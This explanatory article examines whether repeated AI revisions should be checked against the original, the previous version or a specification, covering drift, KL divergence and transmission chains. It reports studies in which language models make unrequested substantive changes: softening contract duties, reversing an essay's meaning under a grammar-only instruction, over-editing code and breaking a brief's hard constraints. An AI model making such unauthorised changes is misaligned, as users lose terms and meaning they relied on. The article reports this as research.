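# Checking repeated AI revisions against the original or against the latest version

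## Repeated AI revision and the versions it can be checked against

Repeated AI revision means having an AI system revise the same thing many times, starting each round from the previous result. People do this with documents, program code and pictures, and AI developers do it with the models themselves. After each round, someone has to decide whether to compare the new version with the previous one, the original, or a set of written requirements. That choice determines which errors are found and which improvements are accepted.

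In an invented example, a supply contract says, "The supplier shall deliver each order within 30 days and shall pay the buyer 1% of the price for each day of delay." The supplier's staff ask a language model to revise the contract thirty times. Revision 4 puts the clause into plainer English and changes "shall" to "will". Revision 9 extends the deadline to 45 days, as the two companies have agreed. Revision 13 makes the tone friendlier, so the supplier now "will do its best to deliver". Revision 21 shortens that to "aims to deliver". Revision 26 cuts repetition and replaces the 1% daily payment with "a credit for delay". A paralegal, who may approve changes to wording but not to terms, compares each version with the one before it and approves all thirty. Each edit looks harmless, but together they have turned a duty to deliver into an intention, and the 1% daily payment into a credit of no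 stated size. The companies agreed only to the longer deadline.

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) cite an American case, Perini v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, in which the omission of a single waiver led to a liability of $14.5 million, over twenty times the contract fee. They planted flaws in thousands of real contracts and found that the language models of the time often missed the subtle ones. Because the flaws were deliberate, the result is evidence of how well models notice small changes, but not of how often ordinary revision introduces them.

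### The terms

Call the first version $x_0$, the result of the first revision $x_1$, and so on up to $x_T$. In the contract, $T = 30$. Each version comes out of the one before it and a request $q_t$:

$$x_t = R(x_{t-1}, q_t)$$

where $R$ stands for the AI system. The *original* is $x_0$, kept unchanged. The *previous version* is $x_{t-1}$. A *specification* is a written statement of what the result must do or preserve; for the contract it might be a one-page list of the agreed deadline, penalty and price. The *reference* is whatever $x_t$ goes up against, whether that is one of these or a mixture. A *step check* compares $x_t$ with the previous version, and a *cumulative check* compares it with the original or the specification.

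An *authorised change* is a difference from the original that someone entitled to do so has asked for or approved. *Drift* is unauthorised difference from the original that builds up over revisions. If $\Delta(x_0, x_t)$ is the list of all differences between the original and the current version, and $A_t$ is the list of authorised ones, then

$$\text{drift}_t = \Delta(x_0, x_t) \setminus A_t$$

where the backslash means "with these taken out". For the delivery clause, $\Delta(x_0, x_{30})$ holds the new deadline, the weaker verb and the vanished 1%. $A_{30}$ holds only the deadline, so the other two are drift.

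Whether an edit is authorised depends largely on whether the person who approved it was entitled to do so. The paralegal's thirty approvals did not authorise any change to the terms, because the paralegal had no say over them. If the company's lawyer had approved the same edits, knowing how they changed the supplier's duty, they would count as authorised. Real cases can be less clear, since a lawyer may approve thirty edits one at a time without ever approving their combined effect.

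### What a step check brings out

A step check usually produces a short list of differences, each linked to the request that caused it. For example, it shows that the 1% disappeared at revision 26, in response to the instruction to cut repetition. It also shows whether the latest round improved the work, which is hard to tell from a comparison with an original many revisions back.

Ivo's *Using Compare Versions in Redline Review*, a help page for an AI contract-review tool, gives the example of a contract after ten rounds of negotiation. The user uploads version 9 as the baseline, and the tool reviews only the edits from round 10. This avoids reviewing points the parties have already settled, but it also means the tool doesn't recheck a bad edit from round 6.

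Lawyers disagree on the right baseline. In *Document-Comparison Etiquette*, Adams published a complaint from a reader who sends out a marked-up draft, only for the other side to reject some of the changes with the word processor's reject button. The rejected text disappears, and the returned draft doesn't show that anything was rejected. Some commenters said a reply should show every difference from the draft it answers. Another wanted it compared with the draft before the complainant's changes, because those changes were only proposals. Another didn't much mind which draft was used, as long as the markup identified it. When two parties exchange drafts, "the previous version" can therefore mean the last draft sent or the last draft received.

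### What a comparison with the original adds

Small edits can add up to a large change even when none of them stands out, and comparing the latest version with the original measures the total. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase sentences and then paraphrase their own output, for five rounds in total. A separate model judged whether each version expressed more or less certainty than the source sentence. On sentences from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Checking the fifth paraphrase against the fourth would have tested only whether the last round raised the certainty.

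The total difference from $x_0$ does not separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, though. In the contract, the new deadline and the lost penalty both show up as differences, and the comparison doesn't show which was wanted. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) builds its prompts from the same fact, giving the model a contract provision with one acceptable and one unacceptable revision. Both revisions differ from the starting text, so someone had to decide which was acceptable.

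A check against the original can also miss a less obvious error, the reversal of an agreed change. Suppose the AI had put the deadline back to 30 days in revision 28 without mentioning it. The deadline would match the original, although the supplier had lost a change that both companies agreed to. A step check at revision 28 would have caught this.

A comparison with the original needs a record of what people have authorised. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a system for producing marketing content in which user-requested revisions follow an explicit list of what should stay and what may change. For high-stakes material such as invoices, *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) suggests that the model present every change before making it and apply only those the user has approved.

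A narrow request can also partly serve as something to check a revision against. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, under various instructions. One instruction was to correct the grammar and leave the content alone. Given that instruction, a Claude Haiku model changed one student's "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. After a single revision the original and the previous version are the same text, so checking against either would have revealed the change, but the instruction is needed to show that it was unauthorised.

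Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, separated errors from authorised changes by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any remaining difference is error. Documents handled by GPT-5.4, now an older model, scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after two such edits and 71.5% after twenty. The method works better as an experiment than as an everyday check because ordinary work rarely includes an inverse for every request.

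### What a specification covers and leaves out

A specification can admit a large change and still rule out a harmful one, because it fixes only the properties that somebody wrote down. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran an experiment entirely on this kind of check. Each task came with a set of constraints that a simple program could verify, such as an exact word count together with certain phrases that had to survive. Every constraint $c$ gives 1 if draft $y$ satisfies it and 0 if not, and success is the product

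$$J(y) = \prod_{c} c(y)$$

so a single failure brings the whole score to zero. After each draft the program reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to put them right. Across 19 models the average success rate ran from 17.4%, for the small Qwen3 1.7B, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A correct and complete report of the errors was therefore enough for the strongest models on these tasks, and nowhere near enough for the weakest.

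Failed runs often returned to a draft the model had already produced. When such a loop includes two or more different drafts, a step check, which compares each draft only with the one before it, finds a change every time even though the work isn't progressing. Detecting the lack of progress requires comparing each draft with older ones too, or scoring it against a specification.

Checking a draft against a specification misses changes to anything the specification omits. A draft could meet the word count, keep all the required phrases and reverse its argument, and $J$ would still equal 1. Something similar happens with code, where the usual specification is a set of automatic tests. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that many strong models, when asked to fix a bug, repair the program but change substantially more of it than the smallest known fix requires. Correctness tests do not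 measure these extra changes, but they can be measured by comparing the repaired program with the original.

Access to the original text also matters during revision. *RCBSF* (2026) tested automated contract revision and found that a model without the exact passage to be fixed often changed unrelated clauses that shared keywords with that passage.

### Texts, images, weights and training sets

The same choice comes up for things that look nothing like a contract.

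| Under revision | Original | Previous version | A possible specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The first draft | The draft before the latest edit | Terms and facts that must survive |
| Image | The picture as first supplied | The output of the last edit | "Change the sky and nothing else" |
| Model weights | The model at the start of a training stage | The model before the latest update, or the last saved copy | Tests of how the model must behave |
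| Training set | The data as it stood before any model output went in | The data that the last model learned from | Rules on sources, accuracy and coverage |

A user editing a photograph might ask for a different jacket, then softer light, then a new background. The face in the fourth picture can match the face in the third very closely and still no longer look like the person in the original photograph. The jacket and light are supposed to differ from the original, so a raw count of changed pixels is of little use, and the comparison has to focus on the face.

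Developers revise a training set when they use one model to rewrite or extend the data for the next. Each version may resemble the last but contain less of the rarer material. At worst, this leads to model collapse, in which models trained in turn on earlier models' output lose accuracy or variety. The original is the data from before the first round of machine writing, though a copy may not have been kept.

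Weights need more explanation. They are the numbers, often many billions of them, that fix how a model turns input into output. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token; a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$, made up of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, to a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

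$$\pi(y \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(w_i \mid p, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The first and longest stage of training adjusts a model's weights to make a vast collection of existing text more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, typically on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of the later stages by comparing how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first stage, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later stages, stops after giving his name and the dates of his two terms.

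In *training by reward*, or reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring method rates them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, or from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input. A training run makes a long series of updates, each of which changes the policy from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$, just as an edit changes a draft.

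### Measuring how far a model has moved

Setting two lists of billions of weights side by side reveals little about how differently the models will behave. Researchers compare the probabilities of their outputs instead, most often with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For a new policy $P$ and a reference policy $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

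where the sum runs over all possible outputs $y$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, one that keeps "shall" in a contract and one that replaces it with "may". Before training, the model keeps "shall" with probability 0.9. Afterwards the figure is 0.6. With natural logarithms,

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.2433 + 0.5545 = 0.3112$$

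The second term dominates because "may" has become four times as likely. If the reference policy had given "may" a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same final policy would have scored 2.09. Lambert explains that this version of the measure heavily penalizes a new model that often produces what the reference model would almost never produce. The measure is not strictly a distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first calculation gives a different value, 0.226.

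No one can list every text a real model might write, so developers estimate the sum by sampling. They have the current model generate answers, calculate the difference between the logarithms of each answer's probability under the two models, and average those differences. In the toy case, a "shall" answer contributes −0.405 and a "may" answer 1.386. Over a long run of samples, 60% "shall" and 40% "may", the average is 0.311.

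The choice of reference matters here as much as it did for the contract. If the model's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.6, the divergences from the previous version are 0.044, 0.028 and 0.023. Their sum is 0.095, less than a third of the 0.311 between the last policy and the first. Developers who penalise KL divergence during training have to decide which reference to use. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, a version fine-tuned to follow requests, but it can also be a checkpoint saved earlier in the reward training. With either reference, the formula treats all shifts in probability the same way, whether the model has learned to answer correctly or to write "may" where the contract needs "shall".

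## How small changes add up over many revisions

A limit on how much each revision may change is a much weaker safeguard than the same limit on the total change. The reason is a simple fact about distances. Write $d(x, y)$ for the distance between two versions, for example the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Going from $x$ to $z$ by way of $y$ is never shorter than going directly:

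$$d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$$

Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, because one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two put together.

### A limit per step and a limit on the total

Applying the inequality along a whole chain of revisions gives

$$d(x_0, x_T) \le d(x_0, x_1) + d(x_1, x_2) + \dots + d(x_{T-1}, x_T)$$

Suppose a step check accepts a revision only if it lies within a distance $e$ of the previous version. Each of the $T$ terms on the right is then at most $e$, so their total is at most $Te$. The final version is $Te$ away from the original when every revision moves the full distance $e$ in the same direction. For example, if each of twenty revisions deletes a different 50 words from a 2,500-word report, each step removes 2% of the original length, and together they remove 40%.

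A cumulative check with the same limit accepts $x_t$ only if $d(x_0, x_t) \le e$, so every accepted version lies within $e$ of the original, however many revisions there are. A single accepted revision can still move the text by as much as $2e$, because two versions can each lie within $e$ of the original but on opposite sides of it. The limit also has to leave room for authorised changes. If the client had asked for those cuts, a 2% cumulative check would still have rejected the second one.

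The argument holds only for a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not. The difference in probability does obey it. When the probability of "shall" fell from 0.9 to 0.6 in three steps of 0.1, the differences added up to the full 0.3, but the steps' KL divergences added up to less than a third of the divergence between the first and last versions. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so ten equal small steps in one direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step. A limit on each step's divergence therefore protects even less than $Te$ suggests.

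### What 2% a revision comes to

If each of $T$ revisions changes the text by $e$, the total change is at most $Te$, and the actual total depends on how the errors combine. If each revision spoils 2% of what is still intact, later revisions have less left to spoil, and the loss after $T$ revisions is $1 - 0.98^T$. If each revision moves the text by 2% in a random direction, many of the moves partly cancel. The square of the total distance is then the sum of the squared steps plus a term for every pair of steps. When the directions are unrelated, the pair terms average out to zero, so the squared distance is $Te^2$ on average. The typical distance is therefore $e\sqrt{T}$, though some chains will go further.

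| Revisions | All in one direction ($Te$) | 2% of what remains | Random directions ($e\sqrt{T}$) | Cumulative limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% | 4.5% | 2% |
| 20 | 40% | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 200%, so no real limit | 87% | 20% | 2% |

Specialists in computer arithmetic face the same choice of assumptions, because a computer rounds slightly at almost every operation. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) gives the two standard bounds on the rounding error in a sum of $n$ products. The worst-case bound grows with $n$. The other, from the mathematicians Higham and Mary, assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. It grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and matches observed errors far better. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls the assumption behind this second bound "useful (if not always realistic)", and *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding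 Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) warns that real rounding errors may not average zero.

The Vancouver Stock Exchange index shows how small errors add up when they all go in the same direction. *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985) quotes a *Toronto Star* report from November 1983 that the exchange calculated its index to four decimal places and then cut off the last digit instead of rounding. After 22 months the index stood 574.081 points below its correct value of 1,098.892. Nievergelt (2000) later described the case in *Mathematics Magazine*. If the lost digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, each cut lowers the index by 0.00045 points on average, so it took about 1.3 million cuts to lose 574 points. With unbiased rounding, the same number of updates would typically have left the index wrong by about a third of a point.

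A language model that revises a text repeatedly under the same instruction probably behaves more like Vancouver's index than like fair rounding, because it has the same tendencies in every round. In the radiology paraphrases that Belem and colleagues studied, the share with inflated certainty doubled between the first round and the fifth. Even a slight bias matters after enough revisions. Suppose each revision moves the text by 2%, of which 0.2% is always in the same direction and the rest is random. After 20 revisions, the typical distance from the original is 9.8%, compared with 9% for purely random steps. After 100, it is 28% instead of 20%, and beyond that the bias contributes more than the random movement.

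Real errors also vary in size. In the round-trip experiments of Laban and colleagues, about 80% of the damage came from occasional failures that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points. A strict step check has a good chance of catching these. The triangle inequality matters for the smaller changes, which can pass each check and still add up.

### When one error affects the next

So far we have assumed that each error stays the same size. In practice, a later revision can shrink or remove an error, or enlarge it, as when a model copies a wrong date from one paragraph into three others. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound that allows for both. The paper is about image editing with diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, but the proof uses nothing specific to images.

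Let $g_k$ be the gap after $k$ edits, meaning the distance between the actual version and the ideal one that the same edits would have produced without errors. Let $s_k$ be the size of the new error that edit $k$ introduces. Suppose that applying the same edit to any two versions leaves them at most $L$ times as far apart as they were before. $L$ is the edit's *Lipschitz constant*. Each new gap is then at most $L$ times the old gap plus the new error, and repeating that step $K$ times gives their Theorem 2:

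$$g_K \le L^K g_0 + L^{K-1} s_1 + L^{K-2} s_2 + \dots + L\,s_{K-1} + s_K$$

If the chain starts from a perfect copy, the first term is zero. If each of 20 edits adds a new error of 2%, $L = 1$ gives the additive limit of 40%. With $L = 1.1$, the limit is 115%, because the error from the first edit can grow by 10% at each of the next 19. With $L = 0.9$, the limit is just under 18%, and it stays below 20% for any number of edits.

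These are upper bounds, so $L$ above 1 allows runaway growth but doesn't guarantee it. Hu and colleagues argue that $L$ rises with guidance, the setting that controls how strongly an image editor follows the text instruction. Raising guidance may therefore make a long series of edits less stable, even as each edit follows its instruction more closely.

When $L$ is below 1, an edit brings every pair of versions closer together. This shrinks errors, but it also shrinks the differences that make each original distinctive. With $L = 0.9$, two different photographs put through the same twenty edits end up at most about 12% as far apart as they began.

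### Whether drift levels off

If errors tend to shrink, drift should eventually level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) reported that divergence in conversations settles at a "context equilibrium". At each turn $t$, they gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation history and measured the KL divergence $D_t$ between the two models' probabilities for the next reply. The test models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, all small or old by current standards.

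The study used two kinds of conversation. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words, while the user spent eight turns asking for conflicting changes such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other, taken from the simulated customer-service tasks in τ-bench, the test model played a customer who wanted to exchange a product or book a flight. Divergence in the customer-service conversations averaged 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.8 for Qwen2 7B and 6.9 for Llama 3.1 70B over all turns, and it stayed within a fairly narrow range from early turns to late ones.

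To estimate the equilibrium, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

Here $a$ is the line's intercept and $b$ is its slope. If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and the average change is zero at $-a/b$. That point was 14.8 for the 70B model, 20.4 for the 8B model, and 1.8 for GPT-4.1 itself when run as a test model.

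This result is solid evidence that divergence didn't trend upward, but weaker evidence that a force pulls it back. For the 70B model, $b$ was −1.05, and a slope of −1 means that the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Unrelated measurements scattered around an average would give the same slope. Eight turns is also a short run in which to look for slow growth.

$D_t$ also doesn't directly measure drift from an original. Both models continue from the same history, so if an earlier reply went wrong, both start from the mistake. GPT-4.1 was given the user's original goal, which ties the comparison partly to the beginning. But a steady $D_t$ means only that the two models' next replies are no further apart than before. If a test model departs from good behaviour by the same amount at every turn, $D_t$ stays flat while the distance from the starting text can keep growing.

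In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models written research briefs with hard constraints, such as a budget, and then pressed them over several turns to make the proposal more novel or to add a component. A judge model scored how well each result kept to the original brief. For two of the models, Kruthof scored every turn. GPT-5.4's adherence did not change. Gemini Flash-Lite stretched or broke a constraint in 42% of proposals at the first turn, 79% at the second, and 87% by the fifth. Its adherence nearly levelled off after the second turn, when most proposals no longer met the brief, but the proposals' complexity kept rising.

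Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether there is a plateau. When Laban and colleagues extended their document edits from 20 to 100, the losses slowed, but all four models they tested kept losing content, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60%. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, found a plateau with a gentler task. They had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, telling it to preserve every claim and number and to leave good sentences alone. With randomness in word choice turned off, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%.

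With the model's default randomness, the average change at each revision, counting the first as $t = 0$, closely followed

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007$$

The first part shrinks so quickly that it totals only about 10%, however many revisions follow. The second part stays at 0.7% per revision. Over a hundred revisions, it could add another 70% if the changes all went in the same direction, but changes to punctuation and phrasing that go back and forth would add very little.

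Randomness made a bigger difference when Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences over and over (*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, 2026). When a model always picked the most probable next word, it soon repeated itself. One alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, GPT-4o-mini was still producing sentences it had never produced before in the last 50 of 500 rounds, in 66% to 76% of chains depending on the source of the text. The new sentences may have varied little in meaning, but these chains had not settled on a final version.

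### Stable versions that have lost the original

By the time a text stops changing, its meaning may have drifted from the original. Wu and colleagues checked for this by having a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare ten of the final abstracts with their originals. It rated the meaning as intact in all ten and chose the final version over the original every time. The sample is small and the judge was a model, but the result suggests that polishing an abstract under strict instructions can produce a stable text that keeps the original meaning.

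Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, measured how similar each revision was to the previous version and to the original. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrote a sentence about music 50 times, with instructions to make it slightly more fluent and keep the exact meaning. On a similarity scale calibrated against human judgements, with a maximum of 1, each version scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against the one before. Similarity to the original settled near 0.75. When the model was instead told to summarise the sentence and then negate it, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2 and the text never settled. These figures are weak evidence because they come from one sentence and one small model, but the first run clearly shows that a chain of revisions can stabilise at some distance from the original.

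The choice of measure can also make drift appear to stop. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model rephrased clinical notes five times, and the researchers trained other models on the results of each round. These models stayed about as accurate at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but they got steadily worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on fine clinical detail. Someone who tracked only the first task would have missed the decline.

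A toy model makes the difference between stability and fidelity easier to see. It is an illustration and doesn't come from data. Let a single number $x$ stand for a version, and let $a$ be an *attractor*, a state towards which repeated processing moves its input, whatever the starting point. Each revision keeps a fraction $r$ of the distance to the attractor:

$$x \;\to\; a + r(x - a)$$

If the original is at 0, the attractor is at 1 and $r = 0.9$, the versions run 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, reach 0.88 after twenty revisions and converge to 1. A step check with a limit of 0.02 rejects the early revisions. If someone accepts them anyway, every step from the seventeenth onwards passes, and by then the version has moved more than four-fifths of the way to the attractor. With $r = 0.98$, the check never rejects anything, because the first step is exactly 0.02 and all later ones are smaller,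 but the versions still converge to 1. After twenty revisions they have moved 33% of the way, which matches the table's figure for losing 2% of what remains.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far real attractors lie from the originals. Experiments on chains of retelling can help measure that distance.

### Adding a pull towards the original

Now suppose that after each revision something moves the result a fraction $p$ of the way back towards the original $x_0$. One full round becomes

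$$x \;\to\; (1-p)\bigl[a + r(x - a)\bigr] + p\,x_0$$

The chain comes to rest where a round leaves $x$ unchanged. Solving for that point gives

$$x^* = \frac{(1-p)(1-r)\,a + p\,x_0}{1 - (1-p)\,r}$$

With the same numbers as before, $r = 0.9$, $x_0 = 0$ and $a = 1$:

| Pull after each revision | Resting point | Revisions to get 99% of the way there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 44 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 22 |
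| 50% | 0.09 | 6 |

A 10% pull toward the original is enough to stop the chain about halfway to the attractor, because each revision also closes only 10% of the remaining distance. Once all three chains have settled, a step check would show no change in any of them. Only a comparison with the original would distinguish the chain that settled at 0.09 from the one that settled at 1.

Pulling the text towards the original also pulls back authorised changes. Suppose the people in charge agree on a change that moves the right answer from 0 to 0.5. With a 50% pull towards 0, the text still settles at 0.09, which undoes most of the change. If they add the agreed change to the reference, so that the pull is towards 0.5, the text settles at 0.55.

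The simplest pull to apply to a language model is a reminder of the original instructions, and its strength varies a lot. Dongre and colleagues repeated the goal partway through their conversations. In the customer-service tasks, this lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings from just under 3 out of 5 to about 3.4. The fitted equilibrium level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. Kruthof had models go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns. The share of proposals that departed from a hard constraint fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama could restate the constraints correctly when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the failures. In the toy model, Llama's $p$ was close to zero. A program can preserve protected wording without reminders by copying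 it back from the original after every revision, which sets $p$ to 1 for that wording.

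## What chains of retelling by people and language models show

In a *transmission chain*, each participant passes on what the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the first such experiments in 1932 and called the method serial reproduction. In his chapter on the method, reprinted as *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), he argued that a rumour, a story or a design changes as it passes through a group until it reaches a "thoroughly conventionalised form", which varies from group to group.

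His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale published by the anthropologist Franz Boas. One participant read it and wrote it down from memory, the next read that version and did the same, and so on. As Cambridge students retold the tale, it moved closer to their own culture. According to a revision guide, Save My Exams' *Key Study*, the participants left out unfamiliar or unpleasant details, such as a contorted face, and the ghosts soon disappeared despite being in the title.

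Bartlett's experiments were informal, and not all of his findings have held up. In one series, successive drawings came to look more like a face, but later researchers who tried to repeat it found no systematic tendency toward faces. There is better evidence that retelling loses detail. In an experiment with word lists, people who had seen the list themselves recalled it equally well on each attempt, but recall fell markedly when the words passed from person to person. Related words that had never been on the list made up a growing share of what people passed on.

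Some stories, and some features of stories, survive retelling better than others. A familiar urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker survived five retellings better than Bartlett's ghost story, and people recalled it more accurately for a strict audience than for a lenient one. In *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke analysed 19,086 retellings by 12,840 people and found that stories stayed about as positive or negative as they were at the start.

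### Why a chain can forget where it started

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions a chain ends up matching its participants' expectations, whatever it started with. They modelled a series of people who each learn a language from the previous learner's speech. Each learner begins with a *prior*, which gives the probability of every possible language before the learner has heard anything. After hearing some data $d$, the learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate a *posterior*, the updated probability of each language $h$:

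$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability that a speaker of $h$ would produce $d$, and $P(d)$ is the average of that probability over all the languages, weighted by the prior. The learner then samples a language from the posterior, so it adopts a language with a posterior probability of 70% in 70% of cases. What the learner says in that language is the data for the next learner. All the learners have the same prior, and each hears only the one before.

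To see what happens in the long run, suppose that some learner speaks each language with exactly its prior probability. This learner then produces data $d$ with probability $P(d)$. The next learner's chance of adopting language $i$ is the posterior for $i$, averaged over everything the learner might hear:

$$\sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i)\,P(i) = P(i)$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the two $P(d)$ terms cancel. The second step holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of $i$ might say add up to 1. So the next learner also speaks each language with its prior probability, as do all later learners. A standard theorem about such chains shows that the probabilities approach these values from any starting point if a chain can eventually get from any language to any other and doesn't just alternate between them.

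Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's data is a single piece of information, while the prior affects every step. Giving each learner more data slows convergence but doesn't change where it ends. The prior in this model covers anything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, including limits on memory, and doesn't have to be innate.

### An example with two languages

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, whose speakers respond the same way to half of all objects and differently to the rest. Each learner sees one object and hears one response, and speakers respond wrongly 5% of the time. The prior is 60% for A and 40% for B.

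If the object is one on which the languages agree, the learner has learned nothing and adopts A with probability 0.6. If they disagree and the response fits A, the posterior for A is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.6}{0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4} = 0.966$$

If the response fits B, the same calculation gives 0.073. A learner taught by a speaker of B meets these three cases with probabilities 0.5, 0.025 and 0.475, and so adopts A with probability

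$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.025 \times 0.966 + 0.475 \times 0.073 = 0.359$$

For a learner taught by a speaker of A, the figure is 0.761. Repeating the step gives the probability that each later learner speaks A:

| Learner | Chain that began with A | Chain that began with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% |

By the fifth learner, the language says almost nothing about how the chain began. Both chains have settled at the 60% in the prior.

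The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling. They then adopt B only after hearing a response that fits B and not A. A speaker of A produces one by mistake 2.5% of the time, so learners rarely switch from A to B. A speaker of B fails to produce one 52.5% of the time, so they often switch from B to A. The two kinds of switch balance when the share of A is

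$$\frac{0.525}{0.525 + 0.025} = 95\%$$

Any prior preference for A between 50% and 95% gives A a 95% share in the long run. This includes a 51% preference, which would hardly show in a single learner.

The outcome also depends on whether every learner can see the original evidence. If they all can, they can update the prior on it before considering what the previous learner said. The same proof then applies to the updated prior, so the chain settles on the posterior given the original evidence. Suppose that evidence is one response that fits B but not A. If only the first learner sees it, the probability of speaking A rises from 7% for the first learner to 59% for the fifth. If every learner sees it, the probability stays at 7%.

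Experiments with people support the basic prediction. *How memory biases affect information transmission* applies a similar analysis to Bartlett's method and tests it in two experiments with simple stimuli that varied along one dimension. The match with the prior is less exact in other settings, such as when each learner hears several speakers.

### Fifty retellings by a language model

A language model has no explicit prior and doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, so the theorem is only a guide to what a chain of models might do. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) measured what such chains do, using 20 human-written texts and passing each one through the same model 50 times. In each chain, the model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. The study tested six models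 and ran five chains for each combination of model, instruction and text, for a total of 1,800 chains. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, are now old.

Programs scored every version for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader would need. For each property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain, $y$, from its value in the original, $x$:

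$$y = I + s\,x$$

Applying the same line repeatedly leads to $I/(1-s)$, as long as $s$ is between −1 and 1. They call this value the attractor's position and $1-s$ its strength. Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, and its line has an $I$ of 0.4 and an $s$ of 0.2. A gloomy text at −0.5 would end at 0.3 and a cheerful one at 0.9 would end at 0.58, both closer to the attractor's position of 0.5. With a strength of 1, the final value wouldn't depend on the original.

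All the combinations had an attractor by this definition, but even a slope of 0.99 would meet it, so the differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to around zero. Instructions to continue the text produced stronger attraction than instructions to take inspiration from it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. Positivity largely survived rephrasing. The direction of change could also depend on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them.

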